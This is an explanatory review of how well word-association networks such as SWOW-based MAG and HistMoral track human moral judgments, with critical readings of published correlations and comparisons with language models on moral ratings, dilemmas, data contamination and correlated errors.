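An auditor can use word associations to pick out cases for review only if the associations track people's moral judgments reasonably well. Researchers have tested word networks against an attitude survey, a scored dictionary and labelled social-media posts. The networks did better than chance on all three, but the agreement was mostly modest, and some comparisons with language models were unfair to the models.

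### A survey of moral attitudes

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries how far they think behaviours such as abortion, divorce and suicide can be justified. Ramezani and Xu used answers from the United States, the Netherlands, Argentina and Uruguay between 2005 and 2022, with 1,000 to 6,000 respondents per question. They looked up each question's keyword among the SWOW cues in the country's language and compared the keyword's MAG score with the survey result.

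In all three languages, MAG matched the survey better than every other method except GPT-4. The other methods included GPT-3.5, the earlier language model BERT, and Word2Vec, which uses word embeddings. MAG also did better than a version of itself that counts emotion words instead of moral ones, which suggests that the moral words carry information beyond how emotional a topic is.

The strength of the agreement is harder to judge, because Ramezani and Xu show the correlations only in a chart and don't say how many survey items they used. There can't have been many, since the survey's latest wave asks about 19 behaviours, and several of them, such as avoiding a fare on public transport, are phrases rather than words. Even if all 19 had matching cues, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.83, so differences between methods could easily be luck.

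Ramezani and Xu also took the absolute value of the survey scores, so that 0 stands for a non-moral issue and 1 for a highly moral one. The test therefore measures moral relevance, and a method could do well on it without predicting whether people approve of bribery or condemn it. Taking absolute values also means that the answer "divorce is always justifiable" counts as a sign of high moral relevance, even though the person who gave it may mean that divorce isn't a moral matter at all.

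Divided opinion can also make a moral issue count as non-moral. If half of the respondents say that something is never justifiable (−1) and half say that it always is (+1), averaging the answers and then dropping the sign gives a score of 0, which counts as non-moral. Dropping the signs before averaging gives a score of 1. Ramezani and Xu describe using aggregate ratings, which suggests that they averaged first. Abortion in the United States would then score close to 0, although Americans argue about its morality more than about almost anything else.

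### Word scores in the eMFD

The tests with the eMFD cover far more words. In these tests, Ramezani and Xu calculated a separate MAG score for each moral foundation, counting only the responses that belong to that foundation in the MFD, and also asked GPT-3.5 to score the words. Xiang and colleagues used the five scores that their global networks give to each word. The table shows the rank correlations with the eMFD.

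| Foundation | Words | MAG | Word2Vec | GPT-3.5 | Global network, people | Global network, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1,895 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Fairness | 1,514 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty | 1,714 | 0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Authority | 1,737 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Sanctity | 1,893 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
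| All | 8,753 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The last row counts a word once for each foundation, so its 8,753 entries come from only 1,909 different words.

A correlation of 0.28 is easier to interpret as a success rate. Take two words at random and ask how often a method puts them in the same order as the eMFD. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to a success rate of

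$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right).$$

MAG's overall correlation of 0.20 corresponds to ordering two words as human raters do about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human global network's correlation of 0.28 corresponds to about 59%, and its best result, 0.47 for care, to about 66%. All these correlations are statistically significant because the samples are large, but an auditor who relied on the network to order two particular words would often be wrong.

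Some of the errors come from the eMFD, since scores based on news passages are a noisy measure of what people think about a word. If the reliabilities were 0.5 for the eMFD and 0.8 for the network (again invented figures), an observed correlation of 0.28 would imply a true correlation of about 0.44. That would be respectable for a screening tool, but nobody has measured the reliabilities.

The overall row can also mislead, because the overall correlation also depends on whether scores for different foundations, such as care and loyalty, are on the same scale. An auditor who looks at one foundation at a time doesn't need them to be. This is why MAG's overall correlation is lower than its correlation for any single foundation. The simple averages of the five foundation correlations are 0.18 for GPT-3.5, 0.26 for MAG, 0.32 for the human global network and 0.35 for Llama's. MAG scores higher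 than GPT-3.5 on these averages, but the two tie in the overall row.

The network built from Llama's associations did at least as well as the human one on every foundation except care, where it was 0.01 behind. Xiang and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama and the eMFD both depend heavily on text, whereas human associations also reflect what people see, smell and feel. This plausible explanation implies that the eMFD may undervalue what is distinctive in human associations. But the test still provides no evidence that associations from people are better than those from a small language model.

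### Swapped figures and a doubtful comparison

Xiang and colleagues conclude that spreading scores through a whole network works better than MAG. But their preprint gives MAG's correlation as 0.21 for authority and 0.30 for loyalty, while both versions of Ramezani and Xu's paper have these the other way round. The table above uses Ramezani and Xu's figures. The case for spreading is stronger on loyalty with these figures, because the human global network's 0.26 is now above MAG's correlation, which drops from 0.30 to 0.21. It is weaker on authority, where the human network's 0.19 and Llama's 0.25 are both well below MAG's 0.30.

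The most likely explanation is that someone copied two numbers into the wrong rows. It is also possible that Xiang and colleagues switched the labels for their own results as well. In that case, the human global network would trail MAG by 0.26 to 0.30 on authority and 0.19 to 0.21 on loyalty. Under either explanation, spreading human associations does not beat a simple count on authority. Its clear advantages are on care and sanctity.

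A more serious doubt is whether the two teams used the same target. The eMFD gives each word two kinds of score. One is the probability that links the word to a foundation, which can't be negative. The other is the average sentiment, from −1 to 1, of the annotated passages in which the word appeared, which the dictionary's creators calculated with an automatic tool. Ramezani and Xu describe their target as the probabilities, but Xiang and colleagues describe theirs as values from −1 for vice to 1 for virtue, which sounds like the sentiment scores.

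The difference matters because the global network's scores are signed. Suppose a network correctly scores five words as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. A target that measures only the strength of the moral connection would score the same words 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the correlation between the two sets of scores would be zero. If Xiang and colleagues had used the probabilities, a correlation of 0.47 for care would therefore be surprising, unless most of the words' scores had the same sign. They probably used the signed scores.

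If so, the columns for MAG and for the global networks report different tests. MAG's figures measure how well a count predicts whether a word is connected with a foundation, while the global networks' figures measure how well spreading predicts whether that connection is good or bad. The second target reflects the mood of news text as much as anyone's moral opinion, so some of the agreement may come from the words' pleasantness. Xiang and colleagues have published their code and data, so rerunning the comparison could settle the question quickly.

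Xiang and colleagues describe MAG as spreading moral scores through a small network around each cue, but Ramezani and Xu used that procedure only to find keywords. Their scores in this test are plain counts. MAG also recognises 1,705 moral words among the responses, while the global networks start from 626 seeds. A fair test of spreading would give both methods the same moral words, signs and target.

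Xiang and colleagues took two precautions against overstating how well their method works. They chose $\alpha$ using 277 eMFD words that they left out of the final test, and they subtracted the seed words' starting values so that these wouldn't inflate the results. The subtraction is imperfect because some of a seed's score spreads to its neighbours and back, but this effect is probably small in a network where the average word has 114 links.

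### Scoring posts and rules of thumb

Ramezani and Xu also tested whether MAG can separate moral texts from non-moral ones. They used Reddit comments, tweets, and short rules about behaviour from the SOCIAL-CHEM 101 collection, such as that it is kind to sacrifice one's own well-being to look after a sick person. They scored each text by averaging MAG's scores for its words.

Because each text is simply moral or non-moral, the correlations have a lower ceiling than usual. If a share $p$ of the texts are moral, a method that ranked every moral text above every non-moral one would have a rank correlation of only $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. That is about 0.86 for the Reddit comments, 0.71 for the tweets and 0.78 for the rules. A correlation of $\rho$ converts to a success rate by

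$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $P$ is how often a randomly chosen moral text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral one. Each cell below gives the correlation, then the approximate success rate.

| Method | Reddit | Twitter | SOCIAL-CHEM 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAG | 0.475, 78% | 0.276, 69% | 0.244, 66% |
| Emotion words instead of moral words | 0.256, 65% | 0.105, 57% | 0.067, 54% |
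| Word2Vec | 0.522, 80% | 0.266, 69% | 0.237, 65% |
| BERT | 0.329, 69% | 0.138, 60% | 0.066, 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.308, 68% | 0.138, 60% | 0.133, 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.375, 72% | 0.209, 65% | 0.187, 62% |

Ramezani and Xu had every method in this table score individual words, reduced to their dictionary forms, and then averaged the results, so GPT-4 never saw the texts. This is the only way to apply MAG to a sentence, but it leaves most of a language model's abilities unused. "He stole the medicine" and "he never stole the medicine" contain nearly the same words, and GPT-4 could have told them apart if it had read them. The table therefore doesn't show that a simple count of human associations handles moral language better than GPT-4.

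The comparison is fairer as a test of word scores, and on that test MAG beat both GPT models. Word2Vec, which learned from text alone, also beat them and did about as well as MAG, so human associations gave no clear advantage here either. The comparison with emotion words is more favourable to MAG, because replacing the moral list with an emotional one cut the correlation by nearly half on Reddit and by more on the other two sets.

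The social-media tests were also easier than they look, because Ramezani and Xu kept only posts on which the annotators agreed. They counted a post as non-moral if every annotator labeled it that way, and as moral if none did. This left about 40% of the Reddit comments and little more than a third of the tweets. An auditor would probably care most about posts like the ones they dropped, where people disagree about whether a moral issue is involved.

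Later tests of language models on the same posts handled disagreement among annotators differently. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a moral foundation as present if any annotator marked it. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which notes substantial disagreement, uses a statistical model of the annotators' competence to estimate how likely each label is to be right. Suppose one of three annotators sees a fairness issue in a tweet and the other two call it non-moral. *The Moral Gap* labels it as a fairness tweet, *Beyond Human Judgment* estimates the probability that the fairness label is right, and Ramezani and Xu leave the tweet out. Scores from these tests therefore aren't comparable, even though the posts are the same.

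### A high correlation with the wrong target

The highest correlation reported for this family of methods is 0.744, which Ramezani and colleagues obtained for 117 concept categories (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.82, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for GPT-4o). But the target was an average of SWOW association scores, the same kind of score they had trained their model on.

The results for individual words are cleaner, because Ramezani and colleagues kept a fifth of the words out of training. For those words, the model's estimates from historical American texts correlated with the association scores at 0.669 for relevance (937 words) and 0.675 for polarity (843 words). With *New York Times* articles, the correlations were 0.645 and 0.665. This is a good result for a model meant to reconstruct associations in decades when nobody collected them, but it doesn't show whether associations are related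 to moral judgment, because the comparison doesn't include anyone's moral judgments.

One of their additional analyses is closer to what an auditor needs because it uses surveys that are independent of the association norms. They report that when concepts gained moral associations over time, surveys tended to show growing public concern about the related issues. However, people can be concerned about something without thinking it wrong.

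### Ratings of the words themselves

An obvious way to test a word's moral score is to ask people how moral or immoral the word is. Psychologists have collected such ratings, usually to choose materials for other experiments. For *Language Nativeness Modulates Physiological Responses to Moral vs. Immoral Concepts*, a study of Chinese–English bilinguals, 20 college students rated 92 English words and 92 Chinese words from 1 (definitely immoral) to 9 (completely moral). The English words the researchers chose as moral, such as "kindness" and "donate", averaged 7.14, and the immoral ones, such as "murder", averaged 2.11.

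These ratings would make a poor test of a network because nearly any method could distinguish words as different as "kindness" and "murder". The researchers wanted two clearly separate groups, so they left out the neutral and disputed words on which a network is most likely to fail.

*Emotion-Driven Moral Evaluation* offers a better model. In this study, 32 undergraduates rated 230 Chinese words for how moral and how emotionally positive they are. The moral ratings were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability with a maximum of 1, was 0.951). With both ratings for the same words, a researcher could check whether a network's polarity scores follow morality or only pleasantness. The words came from writing on morality, so they too include few neutral cases. But the Small World of Words project also collects associations in Mandarin, so a researcher could run the comparison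 without gathering new data.

The nearest equivalent for moral relevance is *The Words of Affectivity*, a set of norms for 400 Polish adjectives that includes ratings of how much each one concerns morality. Negative adjectives tended to be rated as more relevant to morality, but the link was moderate at best. This suggests that people can separate moral relevance from unpleasantness when asked, at least for words that describe people.

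Nobody appears to have compared an association network with ratings like these. A study in English would cost little to run. It could use 500 SWOW cues, chosen to include neutral and controversial words, and have 150 participants rate 100 words each, giving 30 ratings per word. The margin of error on a correlation would be about 0.09. A current language model could rate the same 500 words, which would allow the first fair comparison between a model's direct answers and the network.

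### How closely current models match people

The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest. More recent models match people's ratings of clear moral cases almost perfectly. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked people and models to rate 68 sentences from −10 (very morally wrong) to 10 (very morally virtuous). The actions ranged from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine to desperate patients. The average of 41 people's ratings for each sentence correlated with the models' ratings as follows:

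| Model | Correlation with human moral ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 |

GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are small, cheap models, so this level of agreement doesn't require a frontier system. The models also kept morality separate from grammar when they judged it. The researchers had added grammatical errors to many of the sentences, and these had almost no effect on the moral ratings. (The reverse wasn't true. Several models rated correct sentences as less grammatical when they described something wrong.)

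These figures can't be compared directly with the network's 0.28, because the eMFD is a much noisier target than the average of 41 direct ratings. Cho and colleagues also chose actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and such wide differences produce high correlations. There were only 17 separate actions, each in four versions with different numbers of errors. If the actions are treated as 17 independent items, a correlation of 0.98 has a confidence interval from about 0.94 to 0.99, which is still very high. However, the human raters were all native English speakers, and the 48-country survey found that GPT models were less accurate about people outside the West.

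Agreement is much lower on dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on cases where one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They surveyed 132 people on 20 of the cases and grouped the human and model answers as mostly for breaking the rule, mostly against, or in between. They then counted how often the best-aligned model from each provider fell in the same group as people. The rate was 65% for GPT-4o Mini, 60% for DeepSeek-V3, 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45% for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, and 35% for the Mistral-based model.

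With 20 cases, these percentages are rough. GPT-4o Mini's 13 matches are compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 82%, so the order of the models means little. The measure also penalizes models that give the same answer every time. If people split evenly and a model always refuses to break the rule, the case counts as a disagreement, even though half the people agree with the model. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from most providers tend to be firmer about following rules, which would lower their scores on divided cases.

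The models also responded to different details than people did. When Sauter and Schirmer rewrote a case so that the person at risk was a relative or friend instead of a stranger, people's willingness to break the rule rose by 12 percentage points. Vivid descriptions of suffering raised it by about 10 points, and spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule raised it by about 8. For most models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect. A model's agreement with people on the original cases poorly predicted whether its answers would shift as theirs did.

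Language models may reach the same moral judgments as people for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models with groups of 125 and 742 people on cases in which a person either kept quiet about wrongdoing or reported it internally, to an outside body or to the public. Both groups of people thought best of those who reported internally and worst of those who kept quiet. The models' moral judgments resembled people's, but the motives they attributed to the person did not. Comparing moral ratings alone would not have revealed this difference. The resemblance in moral judgments is also weaker evidence of agreement than a high correlation would suggest, because each correlation in the study rests on only four averages, one per outcome, and a random ordering of four outcomes has a 1 in 24 chance of matching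 people's order.

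## Which judgments a word network can reach

Agreement with human ratings matters only where the network has a score to compare. A network of single words can score a topic such as "abortion" or "divorce". It is much harder to use for particular cases, for issues that arose after participants gave their word associations, and for communities whose members never took part.

### Words with and without a score

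The English norms have more than 12,000 cues. *English Small World of Words study published* (2018) says these cover over 80% of the words in daily use. Coverage of explicitly moral vocabulary is lower. Xiang and colleagues found 626 seed words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) among the cues, or 31% of that dictionary, and could test 2,186 words from the extended version (eMFD), or 67%. The MFD figure probably makes the gap look larger than it is, because the MFD lists several forms of many words and the norms often include only one.

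About 48% of the English cues (5,864) drew at least one moral response. The rest have a relevance of zero, which is still informative because if none of 300 independent responses is a moral word, the true share is probably below 1% (the 95% confidence interval ends at about 3/300). Ramezani and colleagues found that fewer cues, 5,099, have a usable polarity score, meaning one other than 0.5. The other 765 cues with moral responses drew equal numbers of good and bad words, or drew only general terms such as "morality", which the researchers count as moral but as neither good nor bad.

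These counts depend on the researchers' corrections to the moral word list. Removing "family", "mother", "order" and ten other words makes sense for a cue like "nursery", but it affects every cue. Someone who answers "divorce" with "family" may be thinking of a duty to one's children, but that answer no longer counts as moral. "Order" is a moral idea in response to "police" but not to "restaurant", and a single list must count both responses or neither.

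The rule that moved "war" from virtue to vice has the same limitation. When people answer "soldier" with "war", the original dictionary would raise the moral score of "soldier" and the corrected one lowers it, even though those people may not have been judging soldiers. An auditor should therefore recalculate any important score with the original dictionary and see whether the conclusion changes.

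### From words to sentences

Ramezani and Xu score any sentence as they did the social-media posts, by averaging the MAG scores of its words:

$$\text{score}(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{MAG}(w_i).$$

Adding up the scores of a sentence's words ignores their order, so "a doctor lies to save a patient" and "a patient lies to save a doctor" must get the same score. Many people would judge the two differently, because doctors have duties to their patients that patients don't have to their doctors.

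Other changes in meaning also have little effect, or the wrong one. Suppose that "lie" has a relevance of 0.40, "save" 0.20, "patient" 0.12 and "doctor" 0.04, that "never", "Tuesday" and "morning" have 0, and that the calculation skips words like "a", "to" and "on". (All of these figures are invented.)

| Sentence | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| A doctor lies to save a patient | 0.19 |
| A patient lies to save a doctor | 0.19 |
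| A doctor lies to a patient | 0.19 |
| A doctor never lies to a patient | 0.14 |
| A doctor lies to a patient on Tuesday morning | 0.11 |

Removing the lie's good purpose barely changes the score, while adding the time of day lowers it more than denying that the lie happened. Longer descriptions tend to score lower because they contain more neutral words. The average also mixes different senses of a word. Some people who saw the cue "patient" may have thought of the virtue, and their responses would raise the score of any sentence about a hospital patient.

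The loss of negation matters less for relevance than for polarity, since "he didn't lie" is still a remark about a moral matter. For polarity, no score for "not" could solve the problem. Measure polarity as a distance above or below the neutral point, and let a sentence of $n$ words have an average of $m$. Adding a word with score $s$ changes the average to

$$\frac{nm+s}{n+1}.$$

A single word can't both turn a good act into a bad one and turn a bad act into a good one, because its score $s$ would have to be negative in the first case and positive in the second.

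A word network misses intention and consent for similar reasons. "The surgeon operated with the patient's consent" and "the surgeon operated without the patient's consent" differ only in a preposition, and neither "with" nor "without" is likely to have much of a moral score. "By accident" may even make a harmful act look worse than "on purpose" does, if "accident" reminds people of injury and death.

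Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be applied directly to sentences or documents, and suggest that its word scores could support later work on them. Word scores alone probably wouldn't be enough, because a system that combined them correctly would have to work out who did what to whom and why. The obvious tool for that is a language model, which is what the auditor wants to check.

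The tests described so far suggest that this limitation excludes a large share of the moral questions people ask language models, though nobody appears to have measured that share. Huang's dilemmas, Cho and colleagues' actions and Sauter and Schirmer's rule-breaking cases all took at least a sentence to describe, so the network has no direct score for any of them. It could score only a related topic, such as "theft" or "medicine".

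*Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) reports that language models also often decline to judge single words directly, saying that it depends on the context. ChatGPT, asked about "loud shouting", replied that it could be acceptable as a way to express emotion but could also disturb others. To get firmer answers, the researchers wrote a prompt with two examples of clear verdicts, on cutting in line and running a red light, then filtered out items the model still treated as neutral. An auditor who copied this procedure would get clear verdicts to compare with the network scores, but might discard the most sensible answers.

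Using whole phrases as cues is more promising. Researchers could show people "lying to save a patient" and ask for the first three words that come to mind. The score would then reflect the act rather than its separate words, and anyone could still read the responses. Each case would require new data, so this approach suits a few dozen important cases better than the wide variety of questions users ask.

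### Judgments newer than the norms

Small World of Words collected its English responses between 2011 and 2018 and has not changed the official release since October 2018, according to the project's *Research resources*. The data therefore predate the arguments over pandemic lockdowns, vaccine mandates, students handing in essays written by ChatGPT, and AI companions. They also predate the Supreme Court's 2022 decision ending the federal right to abortion, which may have changed what "abortion" brings to mind for Americans. Newer responses are on the project's website, but only as a lightly processed snapshot of the strongest associations for each word.

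The network's associations date from 2018 or earlier, while current language models have learned from text written long after that, so some disagreements are hard to interpret. If a model links "mask" to morality and the network doesn't, the model may be more up to date. An auditor should set such words aside or collect new associations for them before counting the disagreement as the model's error.

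Even two scores from the same norms may be based on responses from different years. The German researchers began with 1,036 cues in 2012 and added three more sets, each time waiting until at least 60 people had answered every existing cue. The English project also added its cues in stages. A difference in scores between an early cue and a late one could therefore reflect a change in opinion between the two periods. Comparing the response dates in the raw data could help researchers detect this.

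### Whose associations the norms record

About half of the English participants were native speakers from the United States, 13% were from Britain, 11% from Canada and 5% from Australia. Women made up 62% of the sample. Of those who reported their education, 81% had at least a bachelor's degree and 37% had a master's. The scores therefore reflect the associations of educated, mostly North American volunteers better than those of English speakers in general.

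Splitting the sample by country doesn't help much. Of the 100 people who answered a typical cue, about five would be Australian. Together they would have given about 15 responses, so one moral word more or less would change an Australian score by about 0.07. The American half of the sample is large enough for a rough national score, but a relevance of 0.15 would still have a margin of error of about ±0.06.

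The project has officially released norms in six languages. The figures below come from its data page and from the published norms.

| Language | Responses collected | Cues | People per cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2011–2018 | over 12,000 | 100 |
| Dutch | released 2013 | 12,571 | 100 |
| Rioplatense Spanish | released 2022 | at least 5,877 | 70 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 2016–2023 | 10,024 | 55 |
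| German | 2012–2025 | 5,877 | 55 |
| Slovenian | to November 2024 | 1,000 | about 20 |

The German norms, published in April 2026, are the newest large set. Their 22,026 participants, like those for the English norms, were mostly female (71%) and highly educated. Aeschbach and colleagues report that 65% of those who gave their education had a higher degree, compared with 33% of adults in Germany. Only 700 of the 5,877 cues are verbs, while 3,921 are nouns. This is a drawback for moral questions, which are often about what someone did. With about 148 responses per cue, a relevance of 0.15 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.06, and a score of zero would be consistent with a true share of up to about 2%.

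Aeschbach and colleagues also compared the German network with the English, Dutch, Spanish and Mandarin ones after cutting them to the same size. On number of links, average link strength, typical distance between words and degree of clustering, every network was within 24% of the highest value. Many of the most common responses were also the same, including words for money, water, food and work. A method that spreads scores along links could therefore behave similarly in all five languages. But "divorce" can have very different moral associations in networks with the same shape, and the researchers didn't test for that.

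Scoring any of these networks also requires a list of moral words in the network's language. Ramezani and Xu used Google Translate to turn their English list into Dutch and Spanish. A word translated without context can end up with the wrong sense. "Kind", for example, could become the Dutch word for "friendly" or the one for "sort". MAG did worst in Rioplatense Spanish, and Ramezani and Xu suggest that the translation may be part of the reason. Having native speakers check the list would be an easy improvement.

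Even an accurate translation may not give the words the same moral weight. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used versions of the eMFD in several languages to measure the moral wording of dilemmas and tested whether that wording predicted which actions language models called permissible. The moral foundations that predicted the models' answers differed between languages and only partly matched known cultural patterns. Where people in each language had written answers to the dilemmas, the models' decisions had only a few, inconsistent links to those people's moral values. These results concern models rather than human associations, but they mean that an audit in English provides little evidence about how the same model will judge a case in another language.

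The available norms also leave out many of the places where an audit is most needed. In the 48-country survey, models' estimates of moral values were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and none of the six released sets comes from either region. The project launched a Vietnamese version in 2013 and an Indonesian one in 2018. Neither has been officially released, but researchers can request the unfinished data.

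Censorship can leave gaps as well. In the uncleaned version of the Mandarin data, the project masked 85 taboo words among the responses and deleted 19 taboo cues. Taboo words are often about sex, insults or bodily functions, and people tend to have strong moral views on these subjects. Anyone who studies sanctity in Mandarin should therefore find out which words are missing.

Smaller studies can reach more countries by testing fewer words. *Free Association Database for a 62-Word Dataset Including Emotion and Colour Terms* presents responses from 1,439 people in 14 countries and seven languages, or about 100 people per country, as many as answered each English cue. The words are colours, emotions and common nouns, so the data are of little use for moral questions. The same design with 62 disputed moral topics would let an auditor compare countries that share a language. Whoever collected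 such data could also set the terms of use. The Small World of Words licence forbids commercial use without permission, so a company would have to ask before using the existing norms to audit a product.

### Extending the scores with a neural network

HistMoral, a system built by Ramezani and colleagues, estimates scores for words and periods that have no association data. It learns how a word's use in text relates to its association scores, then applies this relationship to other words and older texts. It covers more than 20,000 concepts over 150 years of American English.

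The system first builds a network from a collection of texts, such as all the texts from one decade. It links two words if each is among the 100 words that most often stand next to the other, ignoring words like "the". The weight of the link is

$$A_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}\right),$$

where $p(i,j)$ is how often the two words occur together, and $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ are how often each occurs. Words that meet no more often than chance would predict therefore get a weight of zero.

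Next, the researchers ran every sentence through BERT, a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting its context, and averaged the lists for each word. A two-layer graph neural network then combined each word's numbers with those of its neighbours. The researchers trained this network to reproduce relevance and polarity scores computed from the English associations. They trained five versions on different parts of the data and averaged their standardised results.

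The system can score words that were never cues, as well as some two-word names and phrases, such as "genetic engineering" and "yellow fever". It could also help with the age of the norms. The two text collections end in the 2000s and in 2007, but Ramezani and colleagues say the method works with any large collection of dated texts. It could score "deepfake" from recent news, assuming the relation between text and associations hasn't changed since people gave the responses.

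The estimates are too rough to settle a dispute about a single word. Their correlation with relevance scores for held-out words is 0.669, so the system puts two words in the same order as the human data about 73% of the time and leaves 55% of the variation unexplained. The estimates may be less accurate for neutral words. Roughly half of the English cues have no moral responses, but the researchers added only 200 such words to the 5,864 that have some, and drew both the training and the test words from this mixture. The system was therefore trained and tested on few words that people don't moralize, and the reported accuracy mostly reflects words that they do.

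For other phrases, such as "economic challenge", the researchers went back to estimating the score by averaging the scores of the phrase's parts. In one analysis, they looked for political phrases whose moral relevance in the *New York Times* differed most between years when Democrats won elections and years when Republicans did. "HIV", "HIV virus", "HIV infect" and "spread HIV" all appear near the top for Republican years, probably because they share one high-scoring word, so they may be a single finding.

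The larger drawback is that HistMoral scores are less transparent than MAG scores, because they come from thousands of learned weights and from BERT's numbers, which don't correspond to anything a person said. For example, the word "axis" has peaks of moral relevance in the 1940s and the 2000s. These probably reflect the Axis powers and George W. Bush's phrase "axis of evil", but the researchers had to infer this from history. The score also doesn't show whether a peak comes from condemnation of the countries or from a change in the word's meaning.

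Ramezani and colleagues checked whether the system merely detects words that appear next to moral ones. They measured how strongly each word was linked to moral terms in the text and compared this with the system's relevance score. The correlation was 0.53 overall, but close to zero for diseases (0.083) and political figures (0.036). They conclude that the system captures something deeper than proximity. The low correlations show that the scores reflect something besides proximity, at least for those two groups, but not that they reflect what people of the time thought.

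Earlier research had found that people will pay less for things they consider immoral, but in the *New York Times* data, products whose polarity became more negative tended to rise in price. To explain this unexpected result, the researchers had to read the newspaper articles, which discussed price rises alongside environmental concerns, political rivalry and, in 2005, contaminated red meat. An auditor would also have to read the articles to explain a puzzling HistMoral score.

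## Whether the network is independent, and what a disagreement is worth

A word network can correct a language model only where the network is right and the model is wrong. How often that happens depends on where the network's scores come from and how its mistakes relate to the model's. The scores have an *independent origin* if no language model helped produce them. They have *independent errors* if, among words that people judge alike, the model is no more likely to make a mistake on a word when the network has made a similar one.

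A network built independently of the model can still share its errors, because the volunteers may have the same Western slant as the model. Whether the errors are independent matters more to an auditor than whether the origins are, but researchers know less about the errors.

### Have models memorised the norms?

The English SWOW norms are public, so current models may have been trained on them, which researchers call contamination. Nobody appears to have tested for it in association norms, and the closest evidence is about questionnaires.

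Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In one test, the models had to write out an item given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. Their versions had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real items. Plain definitions of the traits scored 0.32, so the average model showed no sign of remembering the wording, but GPT-5 reached 0.56. In another test, the models correctly restored a missing keyword 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

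The models were much better at naming the trait an item measures, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. GPT-5 could also produce answers within about 0.1 points of any score the researchers requested. Han and colleagues count both abilities as contamination, but neither requires having memorised the items. Anyone who reads an item about hurting a defenceless animal can guess that it measures care and can guess which answer would score highly. The evidence of memorised wording is therefore good for GPT-5 and weak for most of the others.

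Association norms should be harder to memorise than questionnaires, because the English set contains millions of responses and a questionnaire has a few dozen items. Llama 3.1 8B shows little sign of having memorised them. It never gave people's most common response to "prejudice". *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation* (De Deyne, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that people's strongest association for a cue typically ranked third among the same model's responses. A model that had memorised the norms would have ranked it first. Larger models may remember more, as GPT-5 did with the questionnaires.

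*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) suggests three ways to deal with contamination. Researchers can search the training data of fully open models, use human data that the model is very unlikely to have seen, or apply statistical tests for memorised text. The statistical tests can miss contamination, and developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so new human data are the safest choice.

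If a model has learned the word-association norms from its training data, it may agree with the network because it is repeating that data, so agreement is less reassuring. A disagreement would still show that the model departs from scores that came from people, despite its exposure to them. Contamination is more serious when it involves the human ratings used to test the model, because it could make the model look closer to people than it is on new questions.

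### Training models on people's associations

Some researchers now deliberately train models on human associations. De Deyne and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on individual participants' SWOW responses, then tested it on cues they had held back and on new, unpublished responses. After training, the model typically ranked people's strongest association first. Its responses to each cue resembled people's almost as closely as a separate sample of people's responses would, and it picked up people's preference for short, common and concrete words.

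A model like this could supply approximate associations for words and phrases that nobody has used as cues. But De Deyne and colleagues don't report whether its moral scores improved. An auditor who used its responses would also be checking one language model with another, even though people's answers had shaped the second one.

If a developer trained the audited model on the word-association norms, its associations would move closer to the human network, while its answers to moral questions might stay the same. The network would then be a poor test of the model's associations. Holding back some cues from training would help only partly, because a model trained on the responses to "murder" has also learned something about "killer". *From Word to World*, by Dai, Zhou and colleagues, describes a related method, CultureSteer, which builds the associations of a particular culture into a model's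 internal representations.

HistMoral, which estimates moral scores from text, is not independent of language models in origin, because it starts from BERT's word representations. Ramezani and colleagues chose the most accurate version, in which those representations also feed directly into the final score, bypassing the network of neighbouring words. BERT is much older and smaller than the models an auditor would check, so its errors may differ from theirs, but nobody has measured the overlap. An auditor who wants scores of purely human origin should use the direct counts.

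### How often language models make the same mistakes

The best argument for using a network is that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger comparison of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the observed rate was 42% and the chance rate was 13%.

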